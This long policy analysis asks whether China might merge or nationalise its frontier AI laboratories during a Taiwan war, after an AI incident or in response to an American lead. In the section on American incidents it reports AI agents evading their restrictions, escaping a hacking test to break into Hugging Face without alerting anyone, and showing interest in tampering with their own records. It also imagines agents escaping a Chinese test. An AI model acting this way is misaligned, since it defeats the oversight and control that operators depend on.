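The rules on defence service may matter more than the rules on chips. The state could assign a DeepSeek engineer to a military unit for months while DeepSeek paid the salary, and DeepSeek would have a duty to support the assignment. The 2010 law lists the kinds of organisation that must provide such service, including telecoms companies and defence research bodies. It doesn't mention AI laboratories, which barely existed at the time, but a laboratory with a military research contract would arguably be covered already.

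#### The local mobilisation offices

When the military requisitions property, the unit states what it needs, and a government at county level or above finds the property, registers it and deals with the owner. Since late 2022 provinces and cities have opened national defence mobilisation offices for this kind of work. The legislature made this possible in October 2021 by suspending parts of several older laws, and the offices took over tasks that military commands, civil-defence bureaus and planning departments had shared. In peacetime they look after air-raid shelters, hold drills and survey what local organisations could supply in a war.

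In Hangzhou, for example, a PLA unit might request a certain amount of data-centre computing power, and the city's office would then consult its survey and serve a notice on Alibaba. The office could probably also list local engineers with useful skills.

But officials designed the system for trucks, ferries, generators and hospital beds, which are much the same everywhere. An office in Hangzhou has no authority over Moonshot in Beijing or MiniMax in Shanghai, and its staff would have little idea which of DeepSeek's researchers mattered. The offices could supply a joint AI project with buildings, machines and people, but a central body, perhaps the Central Science and Technology Commission, would have to choose the laboratories and decide what to train.

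### A laboratory in the first weeks

A Taiwan crisis could begin with a blockade, the seizure of a small island, or a collision at sea that neither side could contain. No public plan covers AI laboratories in such a crisis, so the rest of this scenario is inferred from existing laws, tenders and controls.

The first changes would probably need no mobilisation order. Officials would stop the remaining foreign trips by key staff. The commerce ministry could stop new open-weight releases, and a company would be foolish to publish a strong model that an enemy could download. The internet regulator would tell chatbot companies how to answer questions about the fighting, and might have them switch off features until they complied. Within days, American sanctions would cut off the computing power that companies rent abroad, if they hadn't already lost it under the November 2026 rule.

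At about the same time, the PLA would demand each laboratory's best unreleased model, a version that ran on Chinese chips, and a few engineers to install it on closed networks. The laboratories might be able to delay, but they would find it very hard to refuse. American companies have more room to argue. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic fought the Pentagon over the company's ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. If a Chinese founder tried the same during a war over Taiwan, the case would meet The Cairo Review's first condition for harsher measures, which is that an indispensable laboratory resists state guidance.

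The laboratories would also become targets for American intelligence agencies, which would want to know which models the PLA was using and might try to corrupt them. State security officers would therefore have a good reason to move into the laboratories' offices, inspect their networks and decide who could access the weights. A laboratory that accepted this for its own protection might find it hard to get the officers to leave.

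A partial mobilisation of the coast would give local offices there power over four of the seven laboratories. DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang, which is north of Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. Tencent is in Shenzhen on the southern coast, and MiniMax is in Shanghai. ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing and would be outside the mobilisation.

In these weeks the state could take almost complete custody of people and weights, which is the second rung of the ladder, and direct some of the laboratories' work, which is part of the fourth. It would gain very little from merging the laboratories, because new managers, incompatible software and a move between cities would slow down the people the PLA needed most at that time.

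### A laboratory in the first year

A longer conflict would weaken some of the arguments against consolidation. Foreign customers would be gone, so a company would lose less by doing military work openly. Private investors would be nervous, and a start-up like Moonshot might depend on government contracts to pay its staff. Engineers could no longer leave for California, and many would want to help the war effort. Officials might ration electricity and chips, especially if the armed forces and arms factories needed more of both.

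A war would probably stop the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, the company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, including most of Nvidia's. Unlike an embargo on China, this would also cut off most of the new supply to American laboratories. They would still have far more chips installed than China does, and TSMC's plant in Arizona could make some more. But the American lead in computing power would grow more slowly, and Chinese leaders might feel less pressure to stake everything on one enormous training run. China's own chip factories would meanwhile be short of foreign parts and perhaps under attack.

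Military customers would also begin to want models made for them. A model that helps choose targets needs classified data on radars, ships and past exercises, and the PLA will not send such data to an ordinary company office. The practical solution is a secure facility where engineers from several laboratories work with military staff. It could start with a few dozen people on loan under the defence-service rules while their companies continued other work. A war is most likely to produce a joint AI project this way, and the project would resemble the transfer of scientists to the nuclear ministry in 1961 more than a merger of DeepSeek with Alibaba.

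Such a facility could grow, because once it had the best data and first claim on chips, a commander with access to the top leadership could ask for whole teams. Whether the leaders agreed would depend on how useful they thought a much larger model could be before the war ended.

### AGI or the next software update?

The strongest argument against a wartime AGI project is that AGI might take years even on optimistic assumptions, while an army in combat wants something it can use next month. In early 1942 the German army's weapons office gave up control of the country's uranium research because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. China's leaders, who rarely mention AGI and give no deadline for it, would probably reason similarly, since its arrival is even harder to predict than the bomb's was.

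The PLA's buying habits support the same conclusion. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests, found an emphasis on prototypes and fast purchases. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises the CSET researchers' conclusion that Beijing is trying out available technology on short development deadlines instead of waiting for breakthroughs, and expects small gains to add up. Ukraine and Russia have taken a similar approach since 2022, with many manufacturers changing their drones every few weeks as the other side learned to jam them.

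A better general model would not fix most of the PLA's current problems with AI either. Researchers quoted by Cheung and Lau complained about unstable answers, slow responses over poor networks and tests too small to prove anything. Some said DeepSeek's models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Fixing these faults requires testing, smaller models and good links to sensors and weapons, and dozens of integrators can work on them at once. The 16 chips that the PLA laboratory wanted in May 2025 suggest how little computing power such work can need.

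Still, the armed-police researchers complained about the quality of the models, and they wanted AI that could write code to attack enemy networks. A stronger frontier model could matter within months in cyberattack, because software needs no factory and every improvement can be used immediately. If a wartime government pooled the laboratories, the best candidate for a joint project would be a model that finds and exploits flaws in American systems. But that is a much smaller goal than AGI, and one or two laboratories might reach it without the others.

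The United States did start a long project in the middle of a war. The army took over the bomb programme in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Its scientists were confident that the weapon was possible and feared that Germany would build one first. A Chinese leadership that was equally sure AGI was possible, and equally afraid that the United States would build it first, could make the same decision while fighting. The decision would also depend on the expected length of the war. The leadership would not start such a project for a blockade expected to last a month, but it might for a conflict expected to last five years.

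A further reason for caution is that a single project in one place would give an enemy one target for missiles, sabotage or a cut in the power supply. In 1964, when Mao feared war with the United States, he ordered new factories built in the mountains and scattered over several inland provinces, at enormous cost. Planners today could put several inland data centres under one command, but training across separate sites would be slower, and the state would still have to hide the work from satellite imagery, which can show power lines and cooling plants.

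Much of this changes if the fighting stops without a settlement. Sanctions would probably remain, foreign markets would stay closed and both sides would prepare for more fighting. The PLA would no longer need results by next month, and the leaders would have time for a project that takes years. They would also have lists of the important researchers, engineers already on loan and a working secure facility. As with the atomic bomb, the strongest measures might come after the worst of the crisis, and a private laboratory that had kept its managers through a war over Taiwan might lose them in the following years.

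## Would an AI incident or an American breakthrough do it?

A war would push China's leaders towards a takeover whatever they thought about AI. Two peacetime events could do so by changing how they see AI. One is an incident, in which someone uses a model to help attack Chinese infrastructure or AI agents act outside their instructions. The other is an American breakthrough, a model with an important ability that no Chinese model has. After an incident, officials would want to slow the laboratories down or watch them more closely, but if they feared an American lead, they would want them to work faster.

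### How Beijing would learn of an incident

In February 2025 the party and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, which names AI safety alongside older risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Local governments handle most emergencies under the plan, and the central government intervenes in the most serious. No detailed public procedure covers AI alone, so officials would probably treat the first serious AI incident as a cyber incident. Since November 2025, organisations have had to report fairly serious incidents on their networks within hours.

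| Who runs the network | Deadline | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The regulator for their sector, and the police |
| Central party and government bodies | 2 hours | Their own cybersecurity office |
| Other operators | 4 hours | The provincial branch of the internet regulator (CAC) |

In the worst infrastructure cases, the sector regulator then has half an hour to tell the CAC and the public security ministry, so officials in Beijing could know about an attack on a power grid within an hour and a half.

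Under the rules, a laboratory may have nothing to report if its agents misbehave in a test without damaging a network in China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Guidance on what a laboratory should do next is mostly voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red risk zones. If a model falls in the red zone, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both. In September 2026 an official standards body, working under the CAC's guidance, updated the government's AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework's drafters warned of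 a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and asked whether the technology might escape human control.

The reporting rules also influence who would take charge, because they direct reports of an incident to the CAC and the police. The Ministry of State Security would join if officials suspected foreign involvement. All three are experienced in bans and inspections, but none runs frontier research. The rules give no role to the Central Science and Technology Commission, the most likely organiser of a single project. An incident would therefore first give power to officials who have little interest in building AGI.

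### How China treated the American cases

American laboratories had several incidents in 2026 that Chinese officials could study. In May and June, OpenAI agents reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki during tests and posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. In July, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work on a set of hacking exercises, and some of them escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing open models. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that none of the agents alerted a human. METR, an American group that tests AI models, found that at least a fifth were interested in tampering with their own records.

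Chinese state media presented the Hugging Face break-in largely as a success for Chinese AI. American models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face had used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted experts who concluded that openness and cooperation deal with AI risks better than barriers do. ChinaTalk thinks the rescue story is exaggerated. A Hugging Face manager did say that GLM-5.2 helped to contain the attack, but the company seems to have used it mostly to investigate afterwards.

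Technical specialists were more worried. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat and to use AI to detect and isolate attacks at machine speed. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted fixed limits on each agent's running time, compute, permissions and network access, with an automatic cut-off and stricter disclosure. Companies could carry out these proposals for safer engineering under their present owners.

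The most official reaction came on 17 September, when the Ministry of State Security published an article about the wiki. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry told users to immediately stop any agent that exceeds its authority and to preserve the records. It also criticised the companies involved for noticing the activity within weeks but not disclosing it promptly, after which similar activity reportedly appeared on another site. The ministry did not demand access to Chinese laboratories, though a security ministry could use the same complaint to do so.

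Beijing loses nothing by criticising American companies, so these reactions are weak evidence of how it would treat its own. ChinaTalk judged in September that the government understood the danger but did not yet see it as urgent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, has argued that China will act on AI safety only once it sees it as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy.

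### An incident inside China

If criminals downloaded a Chinese open model, removed its safeguards and used it to shut down a provincial power grid, officials could not recall the weights, but they could stop the next release. The commerce ministry has already made the argument for doing so. A spokesperson quoted by NDTV said its October export controls would "prevent misuse and abuse, ensure that AI remains under human control". After such an attack, the automatic licences proposed for open releases would be very hard to defend.

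Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said in a ChinaTalk podcast called *China's Mythos Moment* that China's easiest domestic step would be to add hacking to the content tests that chatbots already have to pass. He recalled that in 2023 companies delayed models by three to six months while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. He thinks Chinese regulators could now handle a cyber threat about as smoothly as any country's could.

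In a second kind of incident, a laboratory's AI agents would escape from a test and break into, say, a hospital's network. The police and the CAC would probably seize the records, question the managers and stop the tests. The laboratory might lose weeks of training, and its competitors could expect inspections. An order for the whole industry to stop training is less likely, because it would give the Americans time to advance.

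Three earlier shocks in other fields show how Beijing and the provinces have behaved after accidents and scandals.

- Days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections. It resumed approvals in October 2012 under stricter standards.
- In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Officials halted his work, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and the legislature later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime.
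- After a series of deadly mine accidents, Shanxi province from 2008 pushed small private coal mines to merge into larger groups, many of them state-owned. The number of mines fell from about 2,600 to about 1,050.

The nuclear pause and the gene-editing case suggest that an AI incident would lead to a temporary halt and tighter licensing, but the coal campaign shows that accidents can also lead to a takeover. Shanxi had a safety reason to merge its mines, since small operators often lacked the money for proper ventilation and gas monitoring, and the large groups already knew how to run a safer mine. The state has no safer AI laboratory of its own to put in charge. Merging AI companies would leave fewer to inspect, which would make oversight easier but would not make any model more reliable.

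#### Custody of one dangerous model

Officials would want more than tighter licensing if the incident had revealed a model they thought too dangerous for anyone outside the government to use. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's article *China's Mythos Moment* imagined three outcomes if a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, the company publishes the weights, attacks spread, and Beijing imposes stricter licensing on later models. In the second, ministries and large state companies use the model first to repair their own systems, and officials then keep evaluating it for months because nobody wants to be responsible for its release. In the third, the model never leaves the laboratory and the ministries.

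These scenarios are invented, but in the summer of 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, did propose a form of staged access in which a model's power and risks would determine who could use it. If officials chose the users, the state would have custody of the model and part of the power to direct the laboratory, but the company could keep the same owners and continue training other models. A domestic incident would therefore most likely lead to a pause at one laboratory, tighter licensing for all and state custody of an unusually dangerous model, while a merger would require a further reason.

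### The incident channel with Washington

The US and Chinese governments have begun to prepare for an AI incident that crosses borders. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At the presidents' summit that week, the two countries agreed on a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

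ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official accounts, which are very brief and the same in substance. The White House used the term "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council used "AI". Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

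On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But they still needed a threshold for using the channel. Triolo suggested to VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger, while Chan thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closed a hospital.

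A working channel with the United States would require Beijing to know what its laboratories' AI agents were doing, which would give it a reason to demand faster reports and assign technical staff to monitor them. That would be closer supervision, but well short of direct control. The channel could also make a takeover less likely by helping Chinese officials find out whether an intrusion by an American agent was an accident, though a government under attack may not believe the answer.

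### Chinese reactions to Mythos

The closest thing to an American breakthrough so far came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access only to selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected the first Chinese reactions and found few commentators who doubted Anthropic's claims.

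Laboratories that trail the leaders often train their models on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, warned that if the leaders stopped selling their best models, the others would lose this training data and might not even find out how good the leaders had become. The same secrecy would trouble a government, which might have to judge the American lead from rumours and intelligence reports.

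Chinese companies responded by trying to build something similar. In June, 360 unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool that searches for software flaws, and called it China's version of Mythos. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with such a model while Chinese companies had no equivalent. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the company claimed 3,432 discoveries, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify the numbers.

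Zhou had a product to sell and belongs to China's top political advisory body, so he had two reasons to present the danger as a national one. He also admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. His company tried to make up for this by combining weaker models with databases of known flaws, automated tools and human expertise. If that works, China could narrow the gap in hacking without an enormous training run.

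Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, expected it in February 2027. Tang also argued that security comes from openness (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), while officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought regulation might soon change.

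*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August Bloomberg report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, describes Chinese officials who privately saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Reports in June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks must have added to their worry. But the sources said Beijing planned no immediate action against American AI companies. It was preparing responses, such as sanctions or putting American companies on a restricted-entity list, in case Washington acted against Chinese companies.

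Seven months after the announcement, Beijing had talked to its companies, restricted their staff's travel and drafted export controls, but it had no publicly known state project to build a Chinese Mythos. This was probably because several companies were already trying to build the model the government wanted, though officials may have secretly considered a state project.

### How China reads Washington's ties to its laboratories

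The argument for a Chinese state project would be stronger if the United States already had one, and some Chinese analysts think it nearly does. The Cairo Review article reports that Chinese analysts took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its engineers' work inside the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important. Chinese officials also hear American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, and may take this as a sign of Washington's intentions.

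The suspicion extends to commercial disputes. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with their government or military. In September the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry replied by accusing Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and tighter curbs on China. When the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him, the state-owned China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American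 dominance.

Two later American steps would easily fit this view. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". A Chinese official could reasonably ask why an intelligence chief should oversee technology that Washington describes as commercial.

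The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than these analysts draw. The accord isn't legally binding, and Anthropic was still challenging the government in court in August over a ban on federal use of its technology. The American laboratories have kept their owners and compete with one another. If Beijing wanted to copy what has given the United States its lead, it would keep its laboratories private and tie them closely to the security agencies. That would bring security officers into DeepSeek but leave Liang Wenfeng in charge.

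### Why an American lead might matter most

The Cairo Review article lists five conditions for harsher measures and calls evidence of a dangerous American lead "perhaps most important". It doesn't explain why, though the rest of the argument suggests a reason. Beijing can deal with a disobedient founder, a harmful model or offshore data centres by tightening its existing controls, but those controls can't make Chinese models better. If China's leaders thought the United States had a decisive ability that Chinese companies could not or would not match, they would need another way to produce AI, and a state project is the obvious one.

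The condition is that the United States is ahead and China still depends on companies whose incentives differ from the state's. Mythos put the United States ahead in hacking, but Chinese companies' incentives were mostly aligned with the state's, because a company that matched Mythos would win customers, investors and official favour. The incentives would diverge if the necessary model had no commercial use, as might be true of one built purely for military hacking, or if companies preferred to spend their chips on chatbots and shopping agents.

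It also matters how large the American lead is and whether it is growing or shrinking. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. China can tolerate a gap of months if it stays that size, since its companies can wait, learn from what the Americans publish and catch up. In 1986 the Chinese government responded to a similarly slow danger with the 863 Programme, which gave out scattered grants.

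Recursive self-improvement is the breakthrough that would make waiting unsafe for China. If American models began to do most of the work of building their successors, a six-month lead might grow to two years, and a cheaper copy of last year's model would help China little. The leaders might then accept the waste of a single enormous project, but only if they believed that the lead was compounding and that pooling China's chips could still close it. Pooling would at best make the largest Chinese training run several times bigger. Officials who thought the race already lost might prefer to spend the money on defending their networks, or to negotiate.

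### Less AI, safer AI or more AI

An AI incident and an American breakthrough would make China's leaders want different things from the laboratories. State control would appeal to them only if the government could provide what they wanted better than companies do.

| Event | What leaders would want | What the state could add | Likeliest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use an open Chinese model to attack infrastructure | Fewer powerful models in public hands | The power to block releases | Licences for open weights, custody of the strongest models |
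| A Chinese laboratory's agents escape from a test | Safer AI | Inspections and shared tests, but little technical skill of its own | A pause at that laboratory, tighter licensing for all |
| An American model gains one dangerous ability | A Chinese equivalent, soon | Chips, money and classified data | Priority for one or two laboratories, or a small joint team |
| American AI seems to be pulling away for good | Much more AI, at almost any cost | Pooled compute, at a high price | A single project becomes plausible |

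The state is best at restricting AI, since only a government can forbid a release, and it can do so without owning shares in the company. Making AI safer is harder. Officials can require tests and share what one laboratory learns with the rest, but the people who understand how a model fails mostly work for the company that made it. A merged state laboratory might even be less safe, because it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes and its managers would have reasons to hide an accident from their superiors. The companies already want to produce more AI but lack chips, so a government that wanted more AI would try supplying chips before it tried giving orders.

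The most dangerous event would combine an incident with a breakthrough. An American agent might break into a Chinese electricity company, by accident or otherwise, and go unnoticed for days. China's leaders would learn that the country was vulnerable and that the United States had the means to exploit it. The United States would offer assurances through the incident channel, but the leaders would have little reason to trust them. They would want a stronger model quickly and would not want private managers deciding who could use it, so the companies' ambition would no longer reassure them. In peacetime, this is the most likely way for China to get a laboratory under state command, and its first task would probably be to defend Chinese networks.

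## What form could a unified project take, and would it work?

If China's leaders decided to combine the laboratories, the form they chose for the project would determine who gave the orders, who got the chips and how much of the present industry survived. Chinese practice and foreign writing about it suggest four forms. No Chinese plan for any of them is public, so the details in the table are inferences from how Beijing has run other projects.

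| Form | Who would command | Where the chips would come from | What would happen to the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium under a national laboratory | The laboratory's director, probably answering to the Central Science and Technology Commission | State computing centres, plus whatever members lend | They stay independent, lend staff and go on competing |
| New state-owned company | A chief executive chosen by the party | Chinese chipmakers, paid with state capital | They stop training frontier models and build applications on the state's |
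| Private champion with state backing | The founder, who agrees goals with officials | First claim on Huawei's best chips and on imports | The champion grows, while the rest run short and may sell themselves |
| Closed, secured site | One head who reports to the top leadership | Nearly all new chips, and later some of the firms' own | They lose their best researchers but keep existing products running |

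### A consortium

A consortium would disturb the industry least, and small versions already exist. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which leads the national computing network, trains models with Huawei in Shenzhen. In May 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a joint project. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, the project is testing another route to AGI, in which agents that interact with natural environments supplement large models, and there are plans to extend the project nationwide.

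A consortium has also built a very large model. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city and the science ministry, presented Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. More than 100 researchers from different institutions had worked on it. The project trained people well but did not keep them. Tang Jie, who led it, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, are now better known for their companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models have attracted far more users than Wudao did.

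The firms in a consortium would also be competitors. Each would gain by learning its rivals' methods and lose by revealing its own, so it would be tempted to send capable but replaceable engineers and keep its newest ideas to itself. The director of a national laboratory would have difficulty detecting this and even more difficulty punishing it.

### A state-owned company

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, The Diplomat's *Will China Create a New State-Owned Enterprise to Monopolize Artificial Intelligence?* predicted that one or a few state companies would train all of China's general models, which private companies would adapt for schools, hospitals and law offices. The author reasoned that AI was becoming basic infrastructure, like energy and telecoms, and that Beijing would not let private firms handle sensitive data on the whole population. The author also argued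 that many companies training nearly identical models would waste money, as had happened with electric vehicles. Washington was expected to respond with tighter chip controls, leaving the state company dependent on Chinese chips. This would hurt at first but later help Chinese chipmakers.

Nearly four years on, no such company exists. The closest thing is China National Data Group, founded in October 2026. The News reports that state telecoms operators and power utilities back it and that the agency in charge of central state enterprises supervises it. Ding Xuexiang, who directs the Central Science and Technology Commission, attended the launch and called its creation an important strategic decision made at the highest level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Beijing therefore created a central company for data, which every laboratory needs, but left the models to the laboratories.

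Existing state companies train models too. In 2024 China Telecom announced one with a trillion parameters, trained entirely on Chinese chips. No state company's model has ranked with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

### A private champion

The state can rely on a private company without owning it, as it does with Huawei. Huawei's own managers run the company, but they work on officials' priorities, such as the secret lithography project, reportedly with some state funding. An AI champion would similarly keep its founder and shareholders in return for working on what the state wants most.

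DeepSeek is already close to this position. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei engineers have worked in DeepSeek's offices for an extended period and built its requests into their chip designs. In return, Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of the supply of its Ascend 960DT training chip, due in early 2027. DeepSeek said in September that it aimed to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips.

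This looks like a commercial deal, and nothing in the account shows that officials arranged it. But if Huawei keeps the promise, the other laboratories will have trouble getting China's newest training chip, much as they would if a ministry rationed it. Beijing could gain a national champion without intervening.

The state has picked champions before. In November 2017 the science ministry named a "national team" for AI and gave each company a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. The ministry later added more companies. Of today's seven frontier laboratories, only Alibaba and Tencent were on the list. ByteDance was not, and the other four were either very young or did not exist yet. Officials could choose better now, because the leading companies are well known, but the leaders of 2026 may not still lead in 2030.

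### A closed site

The fullest account of the last form is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month story of the race to build AI more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues published the story on 3 April 2025 and based it on trends, interviews and their own guesses. Its leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is invented.

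China's leader has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing. In "mid 2026", Party hawks warn him that "the growing race towards AGI can no longer be ignored", and he sets the nationalisation of AI research in motion. The hawks base their argument on China's shortage of chips and its lag of about six months behind the best American models. There is no war, accident or embargo at the time.

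In the scenario, the takeover begins as a consortium, in which the companies have to share information. Over the following year it becomes a champion's project, as the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their methods, data and computing power. The state sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province, with a huge data centre and secure offices and housing. The researchers will eventually move to this closed site.

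The scenario gives several figures for compute, which are easy to confuse:

- In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute.
- Almost 50% of China's compute then works for the collective, mostly still in the companies' own data centres.
- More than 80% of new chips go to Tianwan, rising above 90% by the end of the year.
- By February 2027 the site holds 40% of China's compute, the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

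Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario that the collective gets only half of China's compute because the rest runs recommendation systems and other services across the economy, or sits in many small clusters. In a later stage they mention, the site holds 60%. The February figure of 40% is slightly generous. They put China's total at 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and the February figure implies a total of about 5 million. Sending 80% to 90% of the 2 million new chips to Tianwan would supply only 1.6 to 1.8 million of the 2 million needed there, so the companies would also have to move some old ones.

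### What happened instead

By early December 2026 nothing like this had happened in public.

| | *AI 2027* in mid-2026 | China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hawks persuade the leader that the AGI race is urgent | Officials reportedly worried about Mythos, but the five-year plan gives AGI one clause |
| First step | Companies must share information | No such duty is public |
| Companies | The best researchers begin to join one collective | DeepSeek raised private capital twice, and new competitors appeared |
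| Site | Tianwan | None is publicly known |
| Share of world compute | About 12% | About an eighth, over a third of it rented abroad |
| New chips | More than 80% go to the site | Several internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each |

The scenario's estimate of China's compute, 3 million H100-equivalents, was close to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in spring 2026. But in the scenario the chips were in China, while ChinaTalk found that about a million were in rented data centres abroad. Officials could not have moved those to Tianwan, and Washington has since restricted access to them. A real collective with half of the remaining 1.8 million would have had about 900,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.5 million in the scenario.

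The forecast for Huawei's output was further off. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to add 2 million of its 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* estimates that a shortage of fast memory limits 2026 production to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of that class. Wing is a venture capital firm rather than a research institute, and the two figures cover different twelve-month periods, but these caveats probably don't account for a gap of about seven times. A central project that relied on new Chinese chips would have grown much more slowly than the scenario assumed.

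The biggest difference is that the industry has a growing number of serious competitors. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reported in October that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started developing their own large models, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Investors are still willing to back private firms. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, described DeepSeek's autumn funding as one of the largest private rounds by any AI company. Investors would have paid much less if they had expected a takeover soon.

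In April 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timelines, published *AI 2027 Update*, which compared the scenario with actual events. It found striking parallels in the United States, including a leading laboratory that withheld a model with strong hacking skills and a public fight between a laboratory and the Pentagon. China's part was "noticeably absent". FutureSearch counted this as evidence against a major Chinese role, but allowed that China's activity might not be known.

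Mythos arrived only weeks before the scenario's date for the takeover, and China reportedly responded by talking to companies, restricting travel and drafting export rules. This weakens the case defenders can make that the scenario is late rather than wrong. Their case is that if China's leaders respond to American progress, slower progress would delay their response too. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding slipped to 2029 during 2025, before he moved it about a year and a half earlier in April.

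The story is also less encouraging about central control than it first seems. After the takeover, DeepCent still falls behind because its models are too weak to speed up its own research. It catches up only after Chinese spies steal the best American model in February 2027, and the stolen model then helps its engineers get mixed Chinese and foreign chips to work together. When an American official suggests nationalising the leading laboratory, industry advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", but nobody in the story makes that argument in Beijing.

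### What a single project would gain

The strongest practical argument for a single project is that pooling chips would allow larger training runs. A closed site housing new chips of one type could support larger runs than a pool of the laboratories' existing chips, which are scattered and of mixed types.

Secrecy would also improve. Seven companies have seven sets of offices, networks and departing employees, and a foreign intelligence agency needs to get into only one to learn something useful. At a single site, officials could cut the computers off from the internet, divide the work so that few people knew all of it, and check everyone who came in. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on the Chinese project do little damage for this reason. Such protection would matter most once Chinese laboratories had something the Americans lacked. If their models trailed the best American ones by months,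 it would protect the government's plans and the models' users more than any technical lead.

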